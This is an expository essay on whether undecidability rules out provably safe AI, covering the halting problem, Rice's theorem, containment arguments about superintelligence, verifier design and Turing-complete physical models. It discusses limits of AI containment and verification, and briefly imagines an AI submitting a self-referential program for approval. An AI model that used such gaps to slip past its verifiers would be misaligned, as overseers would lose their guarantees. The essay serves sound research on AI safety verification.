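# Computability limits on provably safe AI with formal world models

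## What do the proposals promise, and what does undecidable mean?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers give a mathematical guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world instead of relying on tests alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term as a common name for several existing proposals, including Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's provably safe systems and Yoshua Bengio's "cautious scientist" AI. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that there are some questions no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, and whether a system is safe is such a question for many realistic models of the physical world. How much this limits the proposals depends on what they promise and what the theory rules out.

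### The guarantee and its three components

A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* produces or checks evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should include too many possible effects rather than too few.

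The argument for this approach is that testing alone is weak evidence of safety. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions on the road stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles as they get used to them. Any safety argument makes assumptions of this kind, but with a world model they are at least written down, so a regulator can dispute them.

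The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. This definition is wider than the phrase "provably safe AI" suggests, so a theorem that rules out proofs of perfect safety in some cases does not by itself rule out guaranteed safe AI. The converging estimate is much weaker than the other two forms, because nobody can rely on its value at any particular moment without knowing how fast it converges. Dalrymple and colleagues do not count it as a strong guarantee in their grading of verifiers.

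Their formal version makes the dependence on the model explicit. A policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no accident happens. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the verifier's output lies in a range fixed beforehand.

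This calculation is connected to the real world only through m. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research aims, says formal verification offers a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that present methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the risk that the assumptions fail. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a flawless proof covering n steps justifies at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that the real system will behave as proved. If ε is one in ten thousand, that is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000.

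### A vehicle, a wall and a hybrid system

A small example illustrates all the parts. A vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards a wall 42 m ahead, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. It takes 4 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m. The general formula for stopping distance, v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, gives the same answer, 400/10 = 40 m. The vehicle stops 2 m before the wall.

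The vehicle is a *hybrid system*, which means it combines continuous change, given by differential equations, with discrete switches between modes. It has two modes, drive and brake, and two continuous variables, position p and speed v. In both modes p′ = v. In drive mode v′ = 0, so the vehicle keeps its speed. In brake mode v′ = −5 until v reaches zero, after which the vehicle stands still. A state consists of the current mode and the values of p and v. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, describe a run as a sequence of flows, during which time passes and the mode stays fixed, and jumps, at which the mode may change. They restrict the constants in the model to fractions so that the description is a finite text that an algorithm can take as input.

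The specification for the vehicle says that p stays below 42 at all times, which makes every state with p ≥ 42 unsafe. *Reachability* is the question whether some run of a system enters a given set of states. *Safety* means that no run enters the unsafe set. An algorithm that answers one question answers the other by swapping yes and no, and this is why most theorems about safety in this field appear in print as theorems about reachability. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more loosely, for the most important requirements of any kind.)

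At 20 m/s the vehicle covers the 2 m margin in 0.1 seconds, so it touches the wall if the controller starts braking 0.1 seconds late. Now suppose the model specifies only that braking starts at some moment within the first 0.09 seconds. This is *nondeterminism*, which means that the model allows several possible behaviours, here infinitely many, without giving them probabilities. The verifier must cover them all, and it can do so with a line of algebra. The worst case is 1.8 m of driving plus 40 m of braking, or 41.8 m, which is safe.

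The example simplifies one in Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS*, where a car repeatedly chooses to accelerate or brake while an unknown disturbance pushes on it. If the disturbance can weaken the brakes by up to d, the gap to the obstacle must exceed v²/(2(b − d)). For the vehicle here, the 42 m gap is enough as long as d stays below about 0.24 m/s². Fulton and Platzer insist on covering every permitted disturbance, including one that occurs only 5% of the time, because it may well occur during a long drive.

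### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no algorithm exists for a task requires an exact definition of an algorithm. The usual choice is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, which serves as its memory. It can compute anything an ordinary program can.

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that "there's no universal procedure" for doing this (Quanta Magazine, 2025). *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives the proof in a few lines. Programs are finite texts, so one can number them and give one program's number to another as input. If some algorithm solved the halting problem, one could use it to write a program H that, on input x, halts exactly when program x does not halt on input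 x. When H runs on its own number, it halts exactly when it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm can exist.

A problem is *decidable* if a single algorithm halts on every input with the correct yes-or-no answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops, is undecidable but *semi-decidable*, meaning that some algorithm halts on every yes case but may run forever on a no case. The algorithm runs the program and answers yes if it stops. The opposite question, whether a program runs forever, is not even semi-decidable. If it were, one could run both procedures side by side until one halted, and the halting problem would be decidable.

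Only a family of questions can be undecidable in this sense. Poonen points out that for any single yes-or-no question, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. So the safety of the braking vehicle alone can't be undecidable, though safety may be undecidable for a general class of hybrid systems that includes it.

### What simulation can and cannot confirm

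Safety over unlimited time has the same asymmetry as halting. One starting state and one finite run that ends in the unsafe set are enough to show that a system is unsafe, but a claim of safety covers every start and every number of steps. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) uses logicians' labels for these two forms. Unsafety is Σ₁, a claim that some checkable example exists, and safety is Π₁, a claim that no such example exists. For a system that moves in exact, discrete steps, a search through all starts and run lengths will eventually find any violation. If there is none, the search never ends, and there is no general rule for when to stop and declare the system safe.

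In the simplest version of the vehicle, where braking starts at once, simulation settles the question because the vehicle stops after 4 seconds and nothing further can happen. A simulation with rounded numbers could still mislead if the vehicle stopped very close to the wall. The difficulty arises with systems that neither come to rest nor repeat themselves.

Such systems can be very small. Volunteers in the bbchallenge project try to find, among all Turing machines with a given number of internal states, the one that runs longest before halting. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, almost certainly never halts according to probabilistic arguments, but nobody has proved it. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's *BB(6)* page listed 608 unresolved six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once, after contributors had simulated all of them for ten trillion steps. Running that long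 is poor evidence that a machine never halts, because the record holder among the six-state machines that do halt runs for longer than a tower of powers 10^10^10^… with eleven million levels.

### Cost, and the single case

Even a decidable problem may be impractical to solve. Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how the resources an algorithm needs grow with the size of the input. Two classes matter most here. *NP* contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Finding the evidence may be far harder than checking it. *PSPACE* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. It includes all of NP, and researchers believe, but have not proved, that its hardest members, the PSPACE-complete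 problems, need exponential time. Exponential time can be impractical even for small inputs. For example, a memory of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible contents, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all.

Henzinger and colleagues note that reachability is PSPACE-complete even for timed automata, which are hybrid systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks. The same barrier appears in work on current AI agents. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) model an agent as a fixed language model coupled to a general-purpose computer, and prove that no algorithm can predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Bounding the agent's context, values and running time makes the problem decidable, but PSPACE-complete. *The Unverifiability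 of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses "unverifiability" for both undecidability and PSPACE-completeness, which hides a practical difference. PSPACE-completeness describes how the worst cases grow, and a particular system may be much easier to check, as with the vehicle, which takes one division and one comparison.

A developer who wants to certify one product can also ask a narrower question than either of these: is there a proof that *this* system is safe? An individual system can be provably safe even if safety is undecidable for the family it belongs to. Fulton and Platzer note that no algorithm can decide safety for arbitrary control programs and differential equations, but they still prove safety for models like their car by combining human guidance with automated search.

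Undecidability does have some consequence for single cases. Poonen shows that if a family of questions is undecidable, then any fixed set of axioms that a program can list, and that proves only correct answers, leaves infinitely many of those questions without a proof either way. Otherwise a program could decide the whole family by listing theorems until each answer appeared. An unsafe discrete system can always be proved unsafe by writing out the bad run step by step, so the systems without a proof either way are all safe. For example, according to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a contributor called Legion built a 372-state machine that never halts, although the standard axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute this.

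Decidability does not guarantee a proof either. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) studies a property from quantum physics: whether a grid of interacting particles has, at every grid size, a state that minimises all the local interaction energies at once. For particles with a fixed number d of basic states, checking the grid at one cutoff size L(d) settles the question for all larger sizes, so the problem is decidable. But no algorithm computes a valid L(d) for every d. Shiraishi also constructs a grid that, if ZFC (the standard axioms of mathematics) is consistent, has the property but cannot be proved in ZFC to have it. The construction encodes a search for a contradiction in ZFC, which an engineer has no reason to build into a braking controller. For realistic designs, the more likely obstacle is that a proof exists but is too long or too hard to find.

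Even if safety is "undecidable", a developer still has several options. They can verify a bounded stretch of time, verify a simpler and more cautious model, accept an answer that tolerates small errors, or give up on a general algorithm and look for a proof of a single design. Each option gives something up, but the definition of guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues is broad enough to include some of the weaker results. The value of the proposals then depends on which of them remain tractable after such a compromise and what exactly the remaining guarantee covers.

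## Does the halting problem rule out provably safe AI?

Several researchers have used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system. Their mathematics is mostly old and mostly correct. It rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program, but a developer who wants to certify a single system may not need such a verifier.

### Rice's theorem and the reduction

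Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

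The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could decide whether every controller is safe could also solve the halting problem. Suppose the vehicle from the running example has stopped 2 m before the wall. Its computer runs some program M on some input w, and if M ever finishes, the vehicle releases its brakes and drives into the wall. This vehicle is safe exactly when M runs forever. Writing such a controller for a given M and w is mechanical, so an algorithm that decided safety for all controllers would also decide halting for all programs, which Turing proved impossible. The difficulty comes entirely from the controller's unlimited computation, not from the physics.

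M can also encode an open question. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a verifier that settled its safety would also settle the conjecture. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and there is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

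Some specifications are harder to check than others, a difference that Rice's theorem does not capture. Running a program will eventually expose any violation of a rule of the form "never do X". For the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", Pérez-Acle proves that no general procedure can confirm either compliance or violation, because the next request may go unanswered and a missing answer may only be late. The same holds for the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require a visible step where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record can confirm that the step was taken.

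### The application to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Their program HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program does harm. They define containment as blocking a program if it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. This would require the algorithm just ruled out, so they conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

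The conclusion depends on the words "allowing it otherwise", which require the controller to recognise every harmless program as well as every harmful one. Without them, a controller could contain any system by blocking everything, though it would be useless.

It also depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program. This assumption lets them apply a result about arbitrary programs to a single AI. They considered restricting programs and inputs until verification works, as engineers do for train scheduling. They rejected this because they think a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change must use a general programming language and take in the state of the world.

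The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed the argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that developers want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose their calculations for reasons, and nobody would call them unpredictable in principle because of this ability.

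The point about particular programs is correct, so the general conclusion does not follow. The point about subroutines looks weaker now than it did in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run code. But running arbitrary code does not by itself make a system's safety unprovable. For example, the vehicle's computer could run any program to plan routes, while a separate circuit that the program cannot reach starts braking 42 m from the wall. The safety proof would depend only on the circuit and the 40 m stopping distance, so it would not matter whether the route planner halts. Operating systems, which CSER mentions as a success of formal verification, also run programs that their developers have never seen.

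This separation works less well when the AI needs the dangerous channel to do its job. For example, a brake circuit doesn't constrain the advice the system gives its passengers. CSER concedes that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### From all programs to one program

Undecidability alone does not show that a developer's system has no proof of safety. One would also have to show that every method of proof fails on that particular program, but the undecidability proofs only construct, for each algorithm, a program on which that algorithm fails.

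A construction by Pérez-Acle shows this. It starts with any verifier that is *sound*, which means that it approves only safe programs. A program q searches for evidence that would make this verifier approve q, and takes a forbidden action if it finds any. If the verifier could approve q, q would find the evidence and act, and the verifier would have approved an unsafe program. So a sound verifier never approves q, q never acts, and q is safe. This argument proves that q is safe, given that the verifier is sound. A second verifier that takes the soundness of the first as an axiom can therefore approve q, but it will fail to approve some other safe program built around it in the same way.

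Such programs can be short. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each q was as long as its verifier plus about 940 characters of standard code. An engineer has no reason to add that code to a braking controller. An AI that submits its own programs for approval might have a reason to add it, but a sound verifier would reject the program.

### A verifier that may answer "not proved"

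A computable verifier can avoid ever approving an unsafe program if it can leave some programs undecided. The simplest design requires every program to come with a proof of safety and checks the proof line by line, a process that always ends. If the rules of proof are sound, the verifier never approves an unsafe program, whoever wrote it. When the proof is missing or faulty, the verifier returns "not proved", which does not mean that the program is unsafe. Turing's theorem does not rule out such a verifier, because it does not decide for every program whether that program is safe.

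A verifier can have an error rate of zero in its approvals, relative to the world model, if its only errors are rejecting safe systems. Alfonseca and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about approvals when they wrote that the best case in practice is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful.

There are always infinitely many of these, but they may not matter. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs a gatekeeper *must* admit from those it merely *may* admit. The gatekeeper does its job if it admits everything in the first group and nothing forbidden, which can be possible even when safety in general is undecidable. The eBPF verifier, which guards the core of an operating system against faulty extensions, already works this way. It admits only extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

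The number of safe systems that a cautious rule rejects depends on the rule and on which systems people submit. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule, "approve only if the forbidden action appears nowhere", on every model of a few small sizes. It approved 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. All of these models could be checked exactly, so the rule rejected safe ones because it was crude, not because of undecidability. In a separate experiment with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. This suggests that hard cases are rare among random programs. However, the count leaves out programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify, which are the most likely to be hard, and AI systems are not random programs.

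### Building from proven parts

Developers don't have to start with an arbitrary system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check every AI model. They propose starting with a finite set of base models that provably have the desired property and combining them through operations that provably preserve it. Every finite combination then has the property, which gives infinitely many systems with a guarantee. They see this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro, who also propose designing systems for provability from the start instead of trying to verify finished ones.

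Most of the work is proving that the operations preserve the property. Suppose one module keeps the vehicle at 20 m/s and another stops it within 40 m. Each meets its specification, but the vehicle can still hit the wall if the first module hands over to the second 39 m from it. So the proof has to cover the handover as well as both modules.

Melo and colleagues also want AI systems to halt by design. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs, so the question is decidable, but testing them all is infeasible in practice. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible values.

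Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. They assume a computable "judge" that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The judge checks each output while the system is running, and the system replaces any rejected output with one the judge is known to accept. No one has to verify the network. For the vehicle, the substitute would be braking. But the judge must look ahead, because once the vehicle is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, braking can no longer prevent a collision. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

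A guarantee for each output doesn't necessarily extend to an agent that calls the model repeatedly, because the loop may never end even if every call does. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, discusses this problem and suggests a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The paper says that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. Halting isn't always necessary for a safety proof either. For example, a controller that holds a parked vehicle's brakes on forever never halts, but it is easy to prove safe.

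### Newer impossibility claims

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under unusual definitions of those terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if it has a non-zero probability of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

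The proof uses a program similar to q. Let A be a system that labels programs "well-behaved" if they stop on every input. In the simplest version, a program runs A on its own code, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and stops otherwise. If A never labels a program falsely, it cannot output "well-behaved" here, so the program stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program is well-behaved, but A can never output the correct label. In a version with a time limit, for any number of steps T, people can give a short proof that some program will not halt within T steps, but A must output "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps.

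The result depends on a strict definition of AGI, under which a system fails if it leaves a single problem unsolved. The problem used in the proof is a program built around the system's own answer, and a different system could label it correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their results are worst-case and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, although they think self-referential calls may become plausible once systems are general enough. For guaranteed safe AI, the theorem limits the verifier, which must sometimes answer "not proved", but it doesn't prevent a proof that a fixed vehicle is safe in a fixed model.

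Another argument concerns computing time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that, in certain settings, verifying whether a sufficiently expressive policy meets a stringent safety requirement is *coNP-complete*. In a coNP problem, every *no* answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a single input on which the policy acts unsafely. A standard way to show hardness is to take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and build a policy that reads values for the variables and acts safely exactly when those values make the formula true. The policy is always safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values, and researchers know of no method that avoids exponential time on the worst formulas.

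This argument applies only if policies can encode any formula and a single bad input in 2^m counts as a failure. With a looser requirement, sampling can help. If 300 inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use all pass, one can reject a failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence. That is far too weak for a system that could cause a catastrophe, so the hardness result still matters for such systems. But the problem is finite and decidable, and the hardness result, like PSPACE-completeness, concerns only the worst cases. For example, a policy that ignores its input and always brakes is trivial to verify.

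*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the logic of "for all" and "there exists", applied to individual objects. The proof describes a Turing machine's run, ending in a halt, as a grid of times and tape positions. A finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine halts. The paper infers that restricting AI systems to finite machines does not help, because no algorithm can certify safety "across all possible finite hardware configurations".

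The certificate has to cover all configurations, and there are infinitely many of them because each is finite but their size has no limit. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed finite structure, though the search may be extremely long. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore does not rule out proving that a fixed system with a fixed finite model is safe. Nor does it rule out every proof about infinitely many configurations. For example, the formula v²/(2b) gives the stopping distance for every speed and braking rate.

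The paper answers that an AGI will rewrite itself, so nobody can know in advance which configuration to check. It models self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. It then uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the successor has the same safety status as the original, provided the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. It therefore concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

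That conclusion again applies a result about a class to a single instance. Suppose the vehicle's software chooses a new braking point every night, but can only choose points between 41 m and 42 m from the wall. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a single proof covers every night. The paper acknowledges that limiting a system to permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

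Its last main theorem concerns verifiers that test a system on a finite set of inputs at each stage. Any such verifier that approves whatever passes its tests will also approve some sequence of systems that behave well on the tested inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a sound objection to relying on any finite number of tests. But it assumes that the verifier has access only to the system's outputs, and a verifier that reads the program and checks a proof about it can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

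## Why is safety undecidable for models of continuous motion?

In the reduction from the halting problem, the vehicle's computer did all the computing, and the only physical event needed was the release of a brake. For many models of motion, safety remains undecidable even if the computer has a small, fixed memory, because the positions and speeds in the model are real numbers with infinitely many digits. A few such numbers can store as much as the unlimited tape of a Turing machine, and ordinary rules of motion can read and write the digits.

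### A whole memory in two numbers

A *stack* is a list of bits that one can read, add to or remove from only at the top. A number x between 0 and 1 can store a stack in its base-4 digits after the point. These digits represent the bits from the top down, with 1 for each bit 0 and 3 for each bit 1. The first digit counts quarters, the next sixteenths, and so on. The stack 1,0 becomes the digits 3 and 1, so x = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. An empty stack is x = 0.

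Pushing a 1 onto the stack moves every digit one place to the right and puts a 3 in front, so it maps x to x/4 + 3/4. Applied to 0.8125, this gives 0.953125, the number for the stack 1,1,0. Pushing a 0 maps x to x/4 + 1/4. Popping the top bit reverses the push, mapping x to 4x − 3 if the bit is 1 and to 4x − 1 if it is 0. The top bit can be read by comparing x with a threshold between 1/2 and 3/4, since x is at least 3/4 if the bit is 1 and between 1/4 and 1/2 if it is 0. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4 because the encoding never uses the digit 2, so the test never has to distinguish nearly equal numbers.

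Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the cell the machine is reading, nearest first, and the other holds the symbol in that cell and everything to its right. If the machine reads a 1, replaces it with a 0 and moves one cell to the right, it pops a 1 from the right stack and pushes a 0 onto the left one. If the numbers encoding the stacks were both 0.8125, the right one becomes 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25 and the left one becomes 0.8125/4 + 1/4 = 0.453125. The machine also has a finite number of internal states, and each can be given its own unit square in the plane to record which state the machine is in.

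Each of these steps multiplies the numbers by constants and adds constants, so it is an *affine* map. The whole machine is therefore a *piecewise-affine* map, which divides part of the plane into finitely many regions with straight edges and makes each point jump by the affine rule for its region. The point enters the square for the halting state exactly when the machine halts. If that square is the unsafe set, an algorithm that decided safety for every piecewise-affine map would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

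The point stays within a bounded part of the plane, so limiting the size of the modelled world does not restore decidability. Blanc and Bournez (2023) note in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* that reachability remains undecidable even when all the constants are fractions and all the regions are boxes. Two dimensions are enough for undecidability, but whether one is enough was still open when Bournez and Campagnolo (2009) reviewed the field in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*.

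Real numbers can also produce undecidability trivially, when the starting point already contains the answer. Bournez and Campagnolo give the example of an object that never moves. Its position is 2⁻ᵐ if a certain program halts after m steps, and exactly 0 if the program runs forever. Running the program for long enough gives the position to any desired accuracy, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether the position is exactly 0. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring that a program can write down the exact starting point in finite time. The stack encoding meets this condition, since 0.8125 is an ordinary fraction. So does the construction in the billiards paper, which proves that a ball bouncing around a flat table with suitably shaped walls can simulate any Turing machine.

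### From jumps to continuous motion

A vehicle moves continuously instead of jumping from point to point, so the argument needs another step to cover it. Cristopher Moore supplied that step in 1990 by showing that smooth motion in three dimensions can simulate a Turing machine. One way to picture the construction is as a disc placed across a current that flows in a loop. A particle that leaves the disc returns to it at a different point, and one can shape the current so that each round trip carries out one step of the machine. The motion needs a third dimension because the paths of different particles have to wind past each other.

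Moore pointed out that this is a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos. In a chaotic system, a forecast fails because a small error in the starting point grows. In Moore's systems, no general method can predict where the particle will eventually go, even when the starting point is known exactly.

Safety can be undecidable even when objects move along straight segments instead of smooth curves. Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli studied systems in which space is divided into finitely many flat-faced regions and an object moves at a constant velocity inside each one. They proved in 1995 that reachability is decidable for such systems in the plane but undecidable in three dimensions. In the plane, a path cannot cross itself, so it must settle into a repeating pattern that an algorithm can analyse. This argument fails in three dimensions because the path can pass over an earlier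 part of itself.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues started from timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks, and asked how much one can add before reachability becomes undecidable. They showed that it is already undecidable with five clocks and a single variable that can run at two different rates.

The proof uses counters instead of stacks. A machine with two counters can compute anything a Turing machine can, provided it can raise or lower each counter by one and test whether it is zero. In a simplified version of the construction, a clock represents the count n if it reads 1/2ⁿ at the start of each second. Lowering the count by one then means doubling the reading. Suppose the clock reads 0.25, which stands for n = 2:

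- The clock reaches 1 after 0.75 seconds. At that moment the automaton resets it and starts the two-rate variable z from 0 at rate 2. In the remaining 0.25 seconds z grows to 0.5.
- In the next second z continues at rate 1 and reaches 1 after 0.5 seconds. The automaton resets the clock at that moment, so the clock reads 0.5 when the second ends. This stands for n = 1.

To raise the count, the automaton must halve the reading. It nondeterministically guesses the new value, doubles it by the same method, and continues only if the result matches the old reading.

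A trip meter in a vehicle that drives at either 10 or 20 m/s is a two-rate variable of this kind. A model with such a meter and a few timers can therefore belong to a class for which no algorithm decides safety, though most models in the class do not resemble a counter machine. The construction depends on z keeping its value when its rate changes. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable for a related class in which the model must reset a variable whenever its rate changes.

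Switching between modes seems to be important in these results. A *linear control system* follows one linear equation at all times, with an outside input that stays within fixed limits, and nobody has found a comparable encoding for it. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Dantam and Pouly, 2021) proves that whether such a system can reach a given point is decidable in several special cases, and leaves the general question open. One of its examples is a car with a booster at each end, which is close to the vehicle here without the switch from driving to braking. The paper lists reachability as hard or undecidable for piecewise linear systems, which do switch.

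### Smooth equations without switches

Switching is sufficient for undecidability but not necessary. Nonlinear equations can imitate it. Suppose a whole number stores the machine's memory and f is the rule that gives the next number. Bournez and Campagnolo describe a system in which two variables, y₁ and y₂, take turns to move:

y₁′ = c(f(r(y₂)) − y₁)³ · θ(sin 2πt)

y₂′ = c(r(y₁) − y₂)³ · θ(−sin 2πt)

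Here c is a large constant, r rounds any value within 1/4 of a whole number to that number, and θ is a smooth function that is zero for negative inputs and positive for positive ones. During the first half of each unit of time, y₂ stays constant while y₁ moves towards f(y₂). During the second half, y₁ stays constant while y₂ moves towards y₁.

For example, let f(n) = 2n + 1, which adds a 1 to the end of a binary number. Suppose both variables start at 2 (10 in binary). Then y₁ comes within 1/4 of 5 (101 in binary) by time 1/2, and y₂ follows by time 1. Rounding then removes the remaining error before the next step. So this system tolerates small errors, but its numbers grow without limit as the memory fills.

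The function θ is slightly artificial because it is exactly zero over a whole range of inputs, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu showed in 2005 that the simulation still works when the equations contain only polynomials. No variable in such a system ever stands completely still, so the construction has to keep the resulting drift small enough for rounding to correct. The simulation can still use the sine function, because the polynomial equations s′ = u and u′ = −s produce it.

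Polynomial equations are common in engineering. The vehicle's equations are polynomial, even with air resistance proportional to v² added. They therefore belong to a class for which no general algorithm can decide safety.

Bournez and Campagnolo point out that a computer can still calculate the solution of a polynomial system at any given time, to any accuracy, as long as the solution exists at that time. But no algorithm can decide in general whether the solution ever enters a given region. A verifier may therefore be able to compute where the system will be after an hour but not whether it will always stay out of the unsafe set, even though the equations, starting state and solution are all precisely defined.

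Some differential equations have solutions that do not exist for all time. The equation y′ = y² with y = 1 at time 0 has the solution y = 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1, a behavior called *blow-up*. The model has no state after time 1, so a safety claim about later times is meaningless. Blow-up is easy to prove for this equation, but Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial system, whether its solution exists for all time. Roughly, one can add a variable to equations that simulate a Turing machine so that the variable blows up only if the machine halts.

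The polynomial construction uses unbounded space, and other constructions that are equally smooth may have to as well. Moore conjectured in 1998 that an *analytic* map, one given near every point by a convergent power series, cannot simulate a Turing machine on a bounded, finite-dimensional space if the encoding is reasonable. If the conjecture is right, this kind of construction would not work with many standard physical formulas as long as the quantities in them stay bounded. Safety could still be undecidable for them for some other reason.

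### Fluids that compute

World models for weather, aircraft or chemical plants have to include fluids. The *Euler equations* describe an ideal fluid, which cannot be compressed and has no internal friction. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) built a solution of these equations that can simulate any Turing machine. The flow is steady, meaning the velocity at each place never changes, and the path of a single particle carries out the computation. No algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether a particle released there will ever enter a certain region.

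The construction follows Moore in encoding each configuration of the machine as a point in a square. It uses base 3 with only the digits 0 and 2, so that gaps separate the points, much as in the base-4 encoding. Each step of the machine then rearranges blocks of the square. Cardona and colleagues fill in the gaps to get a smooth, area-preserving map of a disc, then build a current that carries each particle starting on the disc back to the disc, at the point where the map sends it.

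To make the current obey the Euler equations, they fix the flow first and then choose a *metric*, the rule for measuring distances in the space, that makes the flow a solution. Engineers cannot choose the metric in this way. The space is a three-dimensional sphere, which is finite but has no edge. Its geometry is the usual one outside a ring-shaped region, and inside that region it has whatever form the computation requires. A later construction works in ordinary flat space, but its flows have infinite energy and are therefore non-physical, according to Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024) in *Towards a Fluid computer*.

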